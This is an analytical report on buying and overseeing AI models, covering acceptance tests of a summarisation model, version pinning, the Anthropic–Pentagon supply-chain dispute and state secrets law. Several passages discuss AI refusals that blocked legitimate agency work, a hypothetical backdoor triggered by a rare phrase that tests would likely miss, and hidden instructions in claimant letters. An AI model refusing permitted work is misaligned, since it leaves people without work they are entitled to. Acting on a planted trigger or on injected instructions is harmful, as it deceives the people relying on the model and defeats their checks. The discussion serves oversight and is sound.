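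About a tenth of the claims include handwritten pages, so a random sample of 630 would contain only about 63 of them. She therefore tests 630 typed files and 630 files with handwriting. Experienced caseworkers compare each summary with the original file. At 15 minutes a file, the 1,260 files take 315 hours. Claims that went to appeal take less time, because the ruling already records which facts mattered.

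The office also checks the notes its own staff wrote on a sample of the same claims. If caseworkers leave out a decisive fact in 2% of files and the software does so in 1%, rejecting the software would leave claimants worse off.

The office doesn't show the integrator its test files, since the integrator could tune the product to them. It also tests the product that its caseworkers will use, including the integrator's standing instructions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the GSA clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools. Zava, a consultant who advises private buyers to copy parts of the clause, recommends trying out this access during a pilot.

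The clause is vaguer about what counts as failing. It lets the government assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she didn't know exactly what that last phrase means and worried that it could become code for views the government dislikes. A vendor can't prepare for such a test or show that it passed. The head of claims' rule is easier to defend because an outsider with the same files could check her count.

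One summary in 630 loses a decisive fact on typed files, and nine do on files with handwriting. In four of the nine, Heron has dropped the word "provisional" before a diagnosis, which looks related to the fault the provider described. The head of claims approves the product for typed files and refuses it for the rest. Under the contract, the integrator gets paid for each type of file only after she signs, so her refusal takes effect, whereas it would only be advice if the office had paid in advance.

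### Keeping the version that passed

The test result describes the product as it was in the week of the test. To keep the result relevant, the office can require a fixed version of the model and notice before anyone changes it.

Commercial terms offer only part of this. Facchini examined the documents of five providers and one hosting company, and found that four of the six offer fixed versions. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that these would stay the same, but its promise excluded infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter but unchanged weights. Disability files often describe overdoses and suicide attempts, so a new filter could make a model refuse files that it had summarised the day before.

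Providers also promise different amounts of notice. Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI, the hosting company, gives two or three weeks before removing a model but only three days before redirecting requests to another. Google states no minimum for its stable versions. Facchini found these promises in online documentation, which the companies can edit at any time, rather than in their contracts.

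Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough for a customer that is ready to test a replacement. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which Zava counted as 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing tools to shut down on the same day. A customer using those tools to compare Sonnet with a replacement would have had to rebuild its test during the notice period, leaving less time to run it.

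The GSA clause also requires the contractor, before replacing a model, to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. This access is more useful than a date, but only to an office that can spare the staff to run tests. Repeating the benefits office's test would take two caseworkers nearly all of a 30-day window, or four caseworkers nearly all of a 15-day window.

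The integrator may not be able to honour the window either. If another company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can. Heron's integrator would be in that position, so the office should ask what notice the provider has promised the integrator.

Even if the contract fixes a version, the office needs to know that it is getting that version. Attestation can prove which model is running if the integrator's hardware supports it. Facchini recommends the simpler measure of naming, in every response, the model that produced it. The GSA clause partly does this for AI agents by requiring the contractor to supply a summary of which models handled a request, if the system records that. Truthful naming would have revealed Google's switch from one Gemini version to the next, but it would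 not reveal a new safety filter around the same model.

### Do frozen versions miss safety fixes?

If the provider corrects Heron's tendency to drop qualifiers, an office that insists on the old version keeps the fault. A frozen model may also remain open to a trick that outsiders have since learned, such as hiding instructions to the model in a claimant's letter. The objection to freezing a model therefore grows stronger the longer the freeze lasts.

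That objection is weak if the freeze lasts only until the office has tested the replacement. An urgent fix may not be able to wait 30 days, so the contract can let the provider install one immediately if it tells the office the same day. The office then runs a short check on 60 files whose decisive facts it already knows. If the update has raised the failure rate to 5%, the check has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. It would probably miss a rise to 1%, so the office still has to run the full test afterwards.

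The provider could also update a model's filters and its weights separately, as Anthropic did when it changed a filter and left the weights alone. If something goes wrong after an update, the customer then knows which part to suspect.

### Hearing about faults after the purchase

Some faults become known only after a customer has started using a model. The GSA clause requires the contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the outputs less accurate or more biased, or that weakens the safeguards. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the contractor found.

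As worded, this duty covers changes. Heron has left out "unconfirmed" ever since its release, so the contractor would seem to owe no notice. The seven days also start only when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that rarely tests its product will have little to report.

The clause may not cover the provider, which knows the most about the model. The clause's definition of a subcontractor covers firms that handle government data, and if the integrator runs Heron on its own servers, the provider never touches a claim file. During the consultation, an Nvidia executive wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That is a sound principle for protecting data, the clause's main purpose, but knowledge of a model's faults stays with the provider. For faults, Reed and colleagues suggest a better principle, which would keep the user primarily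 responsible but give each supplier a share of responsibility according to what it knew, controlled and could have prevented.

User reports don't give customers the information they need to judge a model before relying on it. M-26-04 requires a way for a caseworker to tell the vendor about a bad summary, but it does not require the vendor to warn other customers. In the EU, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the hospitals and offices that use the models.

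The benefits office therefore writes a broader term into its contract, requiring the integrator to pass on any fault, new or old, that it or the provider has confirmed and that could change the meaning of a summary. The integrator can promise this only if its own contract with the provider contains the same term. A provider with thousands of customers may refuse, or may send so many notices that nobody reads them. Limiting the duty to faults that could change meaning should keep the number of notices manageable, though people will disagree about borderline cases.

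### When to test again, and how to stop

Facchini advises customers to treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the code that identifies the provider's setup as a reason for a new audit. A fixed yearly test would be simple to arrange, but it could come eleven months after the change that mattered. The identifying code changes too often to trigger a 315-hour test each time, so the benefits office uses its 60-file check for small signals like that. It repeats the full test when the integrator announces a new model or rewrites its standing instructions, or when the office introduces a new claim form. In March the integrator announces that it will move from Heron to Heron 2, and the head of claims schedules two caseworkers to run the full test in April.

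If the product fails the new test, the customer needs to be able to stop using it. In principle this is easy for the government, because the GSA clause lets it suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

The office can find out whether it could manage without the software by switching it off for a day every few months. Suppose it decides 2,000 claims a week with the software and 1,400 without. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and a gap of that length would leave the office about 1,600 claims behind. It might cope, but only if caseworkers still remember how to work from the full file.

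Moving to another model takes longer, because the replacement needs its own acceptance test. An office that runs this test in advance can switch within days. Otherwise it must choose between a product it knows is faulty and one it hasn't tested. Leaving also costs the government money, because even when it ends a contract over the contractor's failings, the clause limits the contractor's share of the shutdown costs to 25% of the value of the affected order. The contractor must delete the office's data and custom-built components when the contract ends, so the office has to give written instructions beforehand if it wants to keep anything.

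### Can a small buyer do any of this?

The benefits office has spare caseworkers, old files with known outcomes and a federal clause it can rely on, but a rural hospital may have one person who handles all its software. That person can't write an acceptance test for a language model, and a large provider has little reason to answer detailed questions from a customer that spends a few thousand dollars a year.

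Some of the work of evaluating a model needs less expertise than it seems to. A nurse or caseworker can judge whether a summary has lost an important fact, and small buyers employ such people. These buyers are more likely to lack staff time, someone to design the sample, and bargaining power.

Buyers can share all three. If twenty benefits offices each ran the full test, it would take 6,300 hours in total. If they ran it once together, and each then did the 60-file check on its own claims, it would take 615. A provider would also find it harder to ignore twenty offices that threaten to refuse a product together than one office acting alone. OMB has promised federal agencies a shared repository of best practices and sample contract terms, which could also hold test results. Claim files are confidential, so each office can run part of the common test on its own files and share only the counts.

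A model with a good pooled average can still perform badly at one site, as Epic's sepsis model did at Michigan. The local check of 60 files would catch only a large drop in performance. An office with unusual claims, perhaps because many arrive in another language, should do more of its own testing.

A mistake in a shared test also affects every office that relies on it. If the designers leave out handwriting, all twenty offices will approve the product for handwritten files without having tested it on any. Sellers will learn what the test contains and tune their products to it, so the pool has to keep replacing the test cases. Each office should also keep the right to refuse a product, because one office can catch the errors with a second reading, while the same failure rate may be too high for another that has nobody to do it.

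## What could each side see in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

The Pentagon has far more testers, lawyers and money than any rural hospital, yet in 2026 it ended up in court with Anthropic over what Claude might do. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other.

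Officials on both sides gave sworn statements about what Anthropic could see and control. Those statements make the dispute the best-documented case of a provider and a military customer misjudging each other.

### How Claude reached the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California, Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and had no further role in the deployment.

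A Pentagon security agency took 18 months to vet and approve Anthropic for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until late February 2026.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human intentions and runs safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block or change an answer. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or their scores.

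That left the usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit". The version for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned the two uses in dispute. If an officer had used Claude Gov to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would have had no record of it and no way to stop it. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. That may be true, but Anthropic had few chances to object because it could not see the operations.

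Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo dated 2 March that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so, but he dropped that claim from his next declaration a week later. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and it never disputed sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model.

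Michael's mistake is understandable, because someone who knew the commercial service could easily assume that Claude Gov worked the same way. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had disclosed its reasons before acting. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that a formal determination dated 3 March reached the company on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

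Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI runs its own classifiers around its models, which should let it see much more of how the Pentagon uses them. Amodei reportedly dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov.

### A question to Palantir

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports saying that it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of its technology in the operation. In Michael's account, an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude when speaking to a software vendor that supports military operations.

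The executive made the remark to the vendor, so the Pentagon heard about it second-hand. Judge Lin does not identify who passed it on or quote the executive's words. The terms governing this use were in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor, so an executive who wanted to know what Claude had done would naturally have asked the contractor rather than the Pentagon.

Michael took the remark as a warning. He wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, and he complained that the company had questioned, during active operations, a use its own terms clearly permitted. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

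Neither side therefore claims that the operation broke the terms. They disagree about what the question meant, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Judge Lin noted that the executive might have doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the operation was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry, since a commander who hears that a supplier is asking about the last raid may wonder whether the software will work in the next one. But a provider that has set limits on the use of its model has good reason to ask how a customer is using it, and has to ask if it cannot see for itself. If the Pentagon treats such questions as hostile, its suppliers will learn not to ask, and their usage policies will then depend entirely on the Pentagon choosing to comply. A contract could avoid this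 by naming an official with the right clearance to take the questions directly, so that the Pentagon does not hear of them as rumours from a contractor.

### A condition of sale or a veto?

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

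Amodei defended the two bans partly by citing what Anthropic knew about its models. The company believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise.

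Anthropic could have shared knowledge useful to military commanders, such as test results showing how often Claude misidentifies a target, and left the decision to the Pentagon. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and test results cannot resolve that objection.

At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic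 as essential to national security.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Judge Lin described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions are fair. A ban with exceptions is more flexible than an absolute one, but an officer who had to call Anthropic during an operation would need its permission, and might have to reveal secrets to get it.

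No mechanism enforced the existing bans, so the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. They still mattered because a contract term restrains a customer that intends to keep its word. Hegseth's objection to signing one suggests that the Pentagon took such terms seriously.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

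### Drift, hidden faults and the CDC

Michael's memo also described technical dangers that do not require a remote switch. He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of drift, meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

Drift is a problem for customers who use a model on the provider's servers, as Facchini's repeated tests of GPT-4.1 showed. It is much less of a problem with Claude Gov, because the deployed models are static. Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software. To change one, it has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. A static model may still do worse as the work changes, for instance when analysts start asking about a weapon that did not exist during training, but Anthropic would not have caused the decline.

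Before a new version of the model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security, try it on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, although it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon was already doing the kind of acceptance test that the benefits office had to design for itself.

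The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a fault planted by Anthropic, and Judge Lin ruled accordingly. Her ruling concerns the evidence before her, and does not establish that testing can find every planted fault. Suppose a hostile developer trained a model to give bad answers only when a prompt contained a phrase that appears once in 100,000 prompts. The chance that 10,000 realistic test prompts would include the phrase even once is

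1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A careful saboteur would choose a phrase that testers were unlikely to write, so Michael's fear of hidden faults was technically sound. But it applies to every developer of large models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. The government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

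The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a more ordinary failure from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing before Judge Lin suggested that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

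The incident supports part of the Pentagon's case, because it shows that a supplier's choices can keep a government user from getting a legitimate answer even when nobody intends harm. But it is poor evidence of sabotage. A refusal is visible to the user, so it is much easier to detect than a hidden bias, and a customer can look for refusals before relying on a model.

### Two laws and two rulings

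The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) four weeks after Judge Lin's ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

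| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
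| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, since the Pentagon showed no urgency | Harmless, since Anthropic was able to respond afterwards |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different definitions explain much of the split. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law but held that they did not control a case under the broader one.

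The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Pentagon's motive, because both courts relied heavily on Michael's memo. The memo complained about both Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin gave more weight to the complaint about the press. She also relied on Hegseth's public post about the company's "arrogance", and on an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why he would write that if he believed Anthropic might sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

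The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports that view, because he made it conditional on the contract term and did not ask Anthropic to stop criticising anyone. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but not why the government went on to bar Anthropic from agencies with no military role. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing on that wider ban, which only she was reviewing.

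### The next version of Claude

Katsas's reasoning is most persuasive about models that Anthropic has not yet trained. The company told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military would soon fall behind if it kept using its 2025 model, so it depends on whatever its supplier trains next.

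If Anthropic trained the next Claude Gov to refuse any task that resembled mass surveillance, the Pentagon's tests would probably reveal the refusals, and it could decline to install that version. But it would then have to keep using an ageing model or find another supplier, perhaps during a war. Katsas wrote that, for this purpose, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and a principled refusal of a lawful request would hinder a commander as much as any other refusal.

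Read literally, the majority's definition could cover every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. That includes OpenAI, whose safeguards give it a more direct way to block the Pentagon's requests than Anthropic had. The majority would presumably answer that the Secretary still has to find a significant risk, but that test leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

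Henderson would have read the law more narrowly. The word "manipulate" appears there alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the Pentagon could read. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

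Commentators split along similar lines. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the vendor of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

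### Could the Pentagon have done less?

Both laws require the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, proposed the less intrusive step of no longer buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

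Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered alternatives. Hegseth asserted that none was available, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The committees, which were supposed to check the decision, therefore received his conclusion without the reasoning. The Pentagon's own rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract for the Pentagon. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

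The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving. It held that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because the Pentagon knows what it buys directly, but a contractor's product may contain Claude several steps down the supply chain, beyond what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contracts would not remove Claude from those products.

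Judge Lin answered that too, noting that ordinary procurement rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to an excluded firm, and that Michael's memo never mentioned subcontractors. However, the rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a good deal of software that contains Claude. Requiring contractors to declare where they use Claude would have addressed the problem more directly, and the Pentagon needed much of that information anyway to carry out the removal it ordered.

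The timetable also weakens the claim of an urgent threat. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the products of a company that it said might interfere with operations. Replacing software takes time, so a long phase-out does not prove that the fear was false. But if the Pentagon could tolerate the risk for six months, it could probably have given Anthropic a few days to reply. News reports in the California case indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos by about April.

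### Did either court see classified evidence?

The courts' disagreement does not seem to come from one court seeing secret information that the other did not. In California, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. The government offered no evidence that a need to protect sensitive information had stopped it from warning Anthropic in advance.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs, letters and a four-volume appendix filed in the appeal up to late August, a month before the ruling, but no sealed or classified filing. The 2018 law would have allowed secret material, since the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* lets officials recommend a designation "in unclassified or classified form".

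The Pentagon presumably has classified records of the Maduro operation, which might show what Claude did there and how the executive's question spread. There is no public sign that any judge saw them. The Pentagon chose to defend its decision with a short unclassified memo, so the weaknesses Judge Lin found in its explanation cannot be attributed to evidence she was not allowed to discuss. Officials may still have known more than they told either court.

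### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

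The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on the full court's reversal of pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite Anthropic's victory in California.

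### Which disagreements could facts have settled?

Some of the dispute came from missing facts that would have been easy to supply. Michael could have learned from an hour with one of Anthropic's engineers that the company had no remote switch. A written record of the remark to the contractor might have shown whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability or objected to the raid. The Pentagon could also have used its own test results for Claude Gov to show whether the model refused lawful military requests.

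Other facts were not available to anyone. Anthropic could not prove how a model it had not yet trained would behave, and the Pentagon could not prove that its tests would catch a well-hidden fault. More disclosure would have reduced these uncertainties but not removed them. Contract terms could have reduced them further, for example by giving the Pentagon the right to keep a tested version while it examined the next one.

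Even with all of this information, Anthropic would very likely have kept its two bans and Hegseth would have rejected them. Hegseth had heard the company's reasons and called them understandable before he made his threat. His objection, which is a serious one, was to a private company setting limits on lawful operations for which the government has to answer. Anthropic replied that it knew where its models fail, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

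Neither court decided who was right about that. They ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that says no. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and the D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to sell Claude without limits. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress has a better claim to rewrite it than a defence secretary or a software company, but Hegseth did not tell the committees he notified why he had rejected milder measures.

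## What happens when a court or oversight body cannot see classified evidence?

The Pentagon defended its treatment of Anthropic with a public memo, but a person on an intelligence agency's watch list is more likely to face evidence they aren't allowed to see.

Suppose a field report calls a port worker an "unconfirmed" contact of an arms smuggler. Heron drops the word from its summary, the security agency puts the man on its watch list, and the port cancels his pass. He sues the agency and complains to the legislative committee that oversees it. Secrecy can defeat him in four ways:

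- The government withholds the summary as a secret, and the judge decides the case without it.
- The judge reads the summary in private, but the worker never sees it and so cannot explain that the smuggler is his landlord.
- The committee has a legal right to know how the agency uses Heron, but nobody has told it that analysts choose surveillance targets from the summaries, so it doesn't ask.
- The committee receives both the summary and the field report, but nobody on its staff knows that language models can drop qualifiers, so nobody compares them.

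These failures need different remedies. A security-cleared lawyer could speak for the worker when the judge reads the summary in private, but could not help a committee that has never heard of the practice.

### Evidence removed from the case

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set the modern test in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia during a test of secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, but offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything unclassified.

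The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the report so that he could decide whether it was privileged. When the Air Force refused that too, he treated its negligence as proved, and the widows won. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment without having seen the report, and set out how judges should handle such claims:

1. The head of the department that holds the secret must consider the matter personally and claim the privilege formally.
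2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret.
3. The more the person suing needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need outweighs them.

Under *Reynolds*, a judge who is satisfied from the circumstances alone that a document should stay secret should not insist on reading it, even in private. In that case, the aircraft carried secret equipment, and the government had offered to let the surviving crew testify, which made the widows' need for the document seem small.

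The Air Force later declassified the report. According to a new petition in the case, described by Inside the Air Force (2003), it contained nothing about the secret equipment and revealed only that the Air Force was at fault. The ABA Journal, discussing Barry Siegel's book on the case, also described the report as showing signs of negligence and containing no secrets. The privilege claim was not necessarily dishonest, because the report might still have given an enemy useful information about the bomber. But the Supreme Court had assumed that the report probably mentioned the equipment, and any judge who read it could have corrected that assumption.

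In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the disputed fact had been public for years. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held and tortured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2015 that part of this happened in Poland. Polish prosecutors investigated, and the US government twice refused to give them information. The prosecutors then invited Zubaydah's lawyers to submit evidence, so he asked a US court to order testimony from two former CIA contractors who had designed the interrogation programme.

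The CIA's director argued that the former CIA contractors' answers would confirm or deny that Poland had cooperated. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a state secret, because press reports and a foreign court's findings left some doubt that a CIA insider's testimony would remove. Zubaydah's lawyers had said they cared more about what happened to him than where. The majority concluded from this that he had little need for testimony about the location, and ordered the lower court to dismiss his application.

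Several justices thought the lower court could have separated the secret information from the rest. Elena Kagan agreed that the location was secret, but would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment as long as the location was left out. Neil Gorsuch, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, proposed using code names for places, an idea the trial judge had rejected as unworkable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022), some of the justices who voted for dismissal suggested that he could apply again with questions that did not point to Poland, which 12 of his 13 document requests had mentioned.

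### What happens to the claim?

*The Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy, 2025) explains that when a court excludes evidence, the lawsuit in principle continues without it. The port worker could still win if he had a letter from the port blaming the watch list and an unclassified email admitting the mistake. If the secret summary is his only proof, he loses for lack of evidence, even if everything he says is true.

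A judge can also dismiss a case at the start because its whole subject is secret. This rule goes back to *Totten v. United States* (1875), a dispute over payment for spying during the Civil War. *The State Secrets Sidestep*, an article published by the Cato Institute, calls the rule an extremely narrow bar, separate from the one in *Reynolds*, and says the executive branch has tried with some success to blur the distinction. The difference matters to the port worker because under *Reynolds* he can at least look for other proof.

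Murphy argues that the two rules have now merged, and that after *Zubaydah* judges will mostly dismiss a case once the government claims the privilege. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling more narrowly, as a decision about one set of questions that left judges free to separate secret from harmless material in other cases. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, since the majority repeated that judges must decide for themselves whether the privilege applies. But the practical effect gives Murphy's argument some support, because Zubaydah obtained no testimony on any subject.

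The government bears more of the burden of secrecy when it prosecutes someone. The *Reynolds* opinion explains that a government that brings criminal charges must either disclose material that might help the defence or let the defendant go. If prosecutors charged the port worker with smuggling, they might have to drop the case to keep the summary secret. When he sues the government, it can keep the summary secret without giving anything up, and doing so may win it the case.

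### Why would a government hide evidence from a judge?

An informant whose name leaks may be killed, and other people will then be slower to volunteer. Foreign intelligence services also worry about exposure. In *Zubaydah*, the CIA's director described the agency's relationships with them as "based on mutual trust" that neither side will reveal the relationship. A partner has little reason to care whether a leak came from an agency or a courtroom. Weapons also lose value when an enemy understands them, as the Air Force argued about its electronics.

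The government may reasonably resist showing classified evidence to a court when the evidence would make little difference to the outcome. Judges can usually keep a secret, but each additional reader adds some risk, as do the clerks, copies and storage that come with a court case.

Facts that look harmless can also reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose 400 foreign officials knew of a plan, and one of them told the CIA. A reader learns from one court filing that the informant was among the 40 officials who attended a meeting, and from another that the informant was among the one in twenty who had seen a map. If attending the meeting and seeing the map were unrelated, only about two officials fit both descriptions. Records of how an agency uses a language model carry this risk too, because the prompts show what its analysts already know and what they are trying to find out.

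This argument is sound, but people outside the agency cannot easily test it. Only the agency knows which other facts are already in circulation, so it could use the argument to withhold almost anything. A judge can ask the agency to explain in private which facts would combine and what they would reveal. The agency's claim is weaker if it cannot answer than if it can identify specific facts, such as the meeting and the map.

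### A judge who hears only one side

Courts sometimes review evidence ex parte and in camera, meaning that one side shows it to the judge in private. This is better than excluding the evidence, because the judge can check whether the government's description of it is accurate. But a judge reading the summary about the port worker would see an unqualified statement that he is a smuggler's contact. The agency's lawyer would have no reason to doubt it, and probably wouldn't know that Heron drops qualifiers. The worker could name his landlord, and an expert on his side would ask to see the field report, but neither is in the room, so the judge has to think of these points alone.

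Congress chose this procedure for companies that the government excludes from its supply chain. Section 1327 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* sets the rules for challenges under the 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. A company has 60 days to file its petition. The government then files the information that the responsible official relied on, and the company receives whatever is unclassified and not otherwise protected. Only the judges may see:

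- classified information
- sensitive security information, a category used mainly for transport security
- privileged law-enforcement information
- information from foreign-intelligence surveillance
- anything that another law protects or makes privileged

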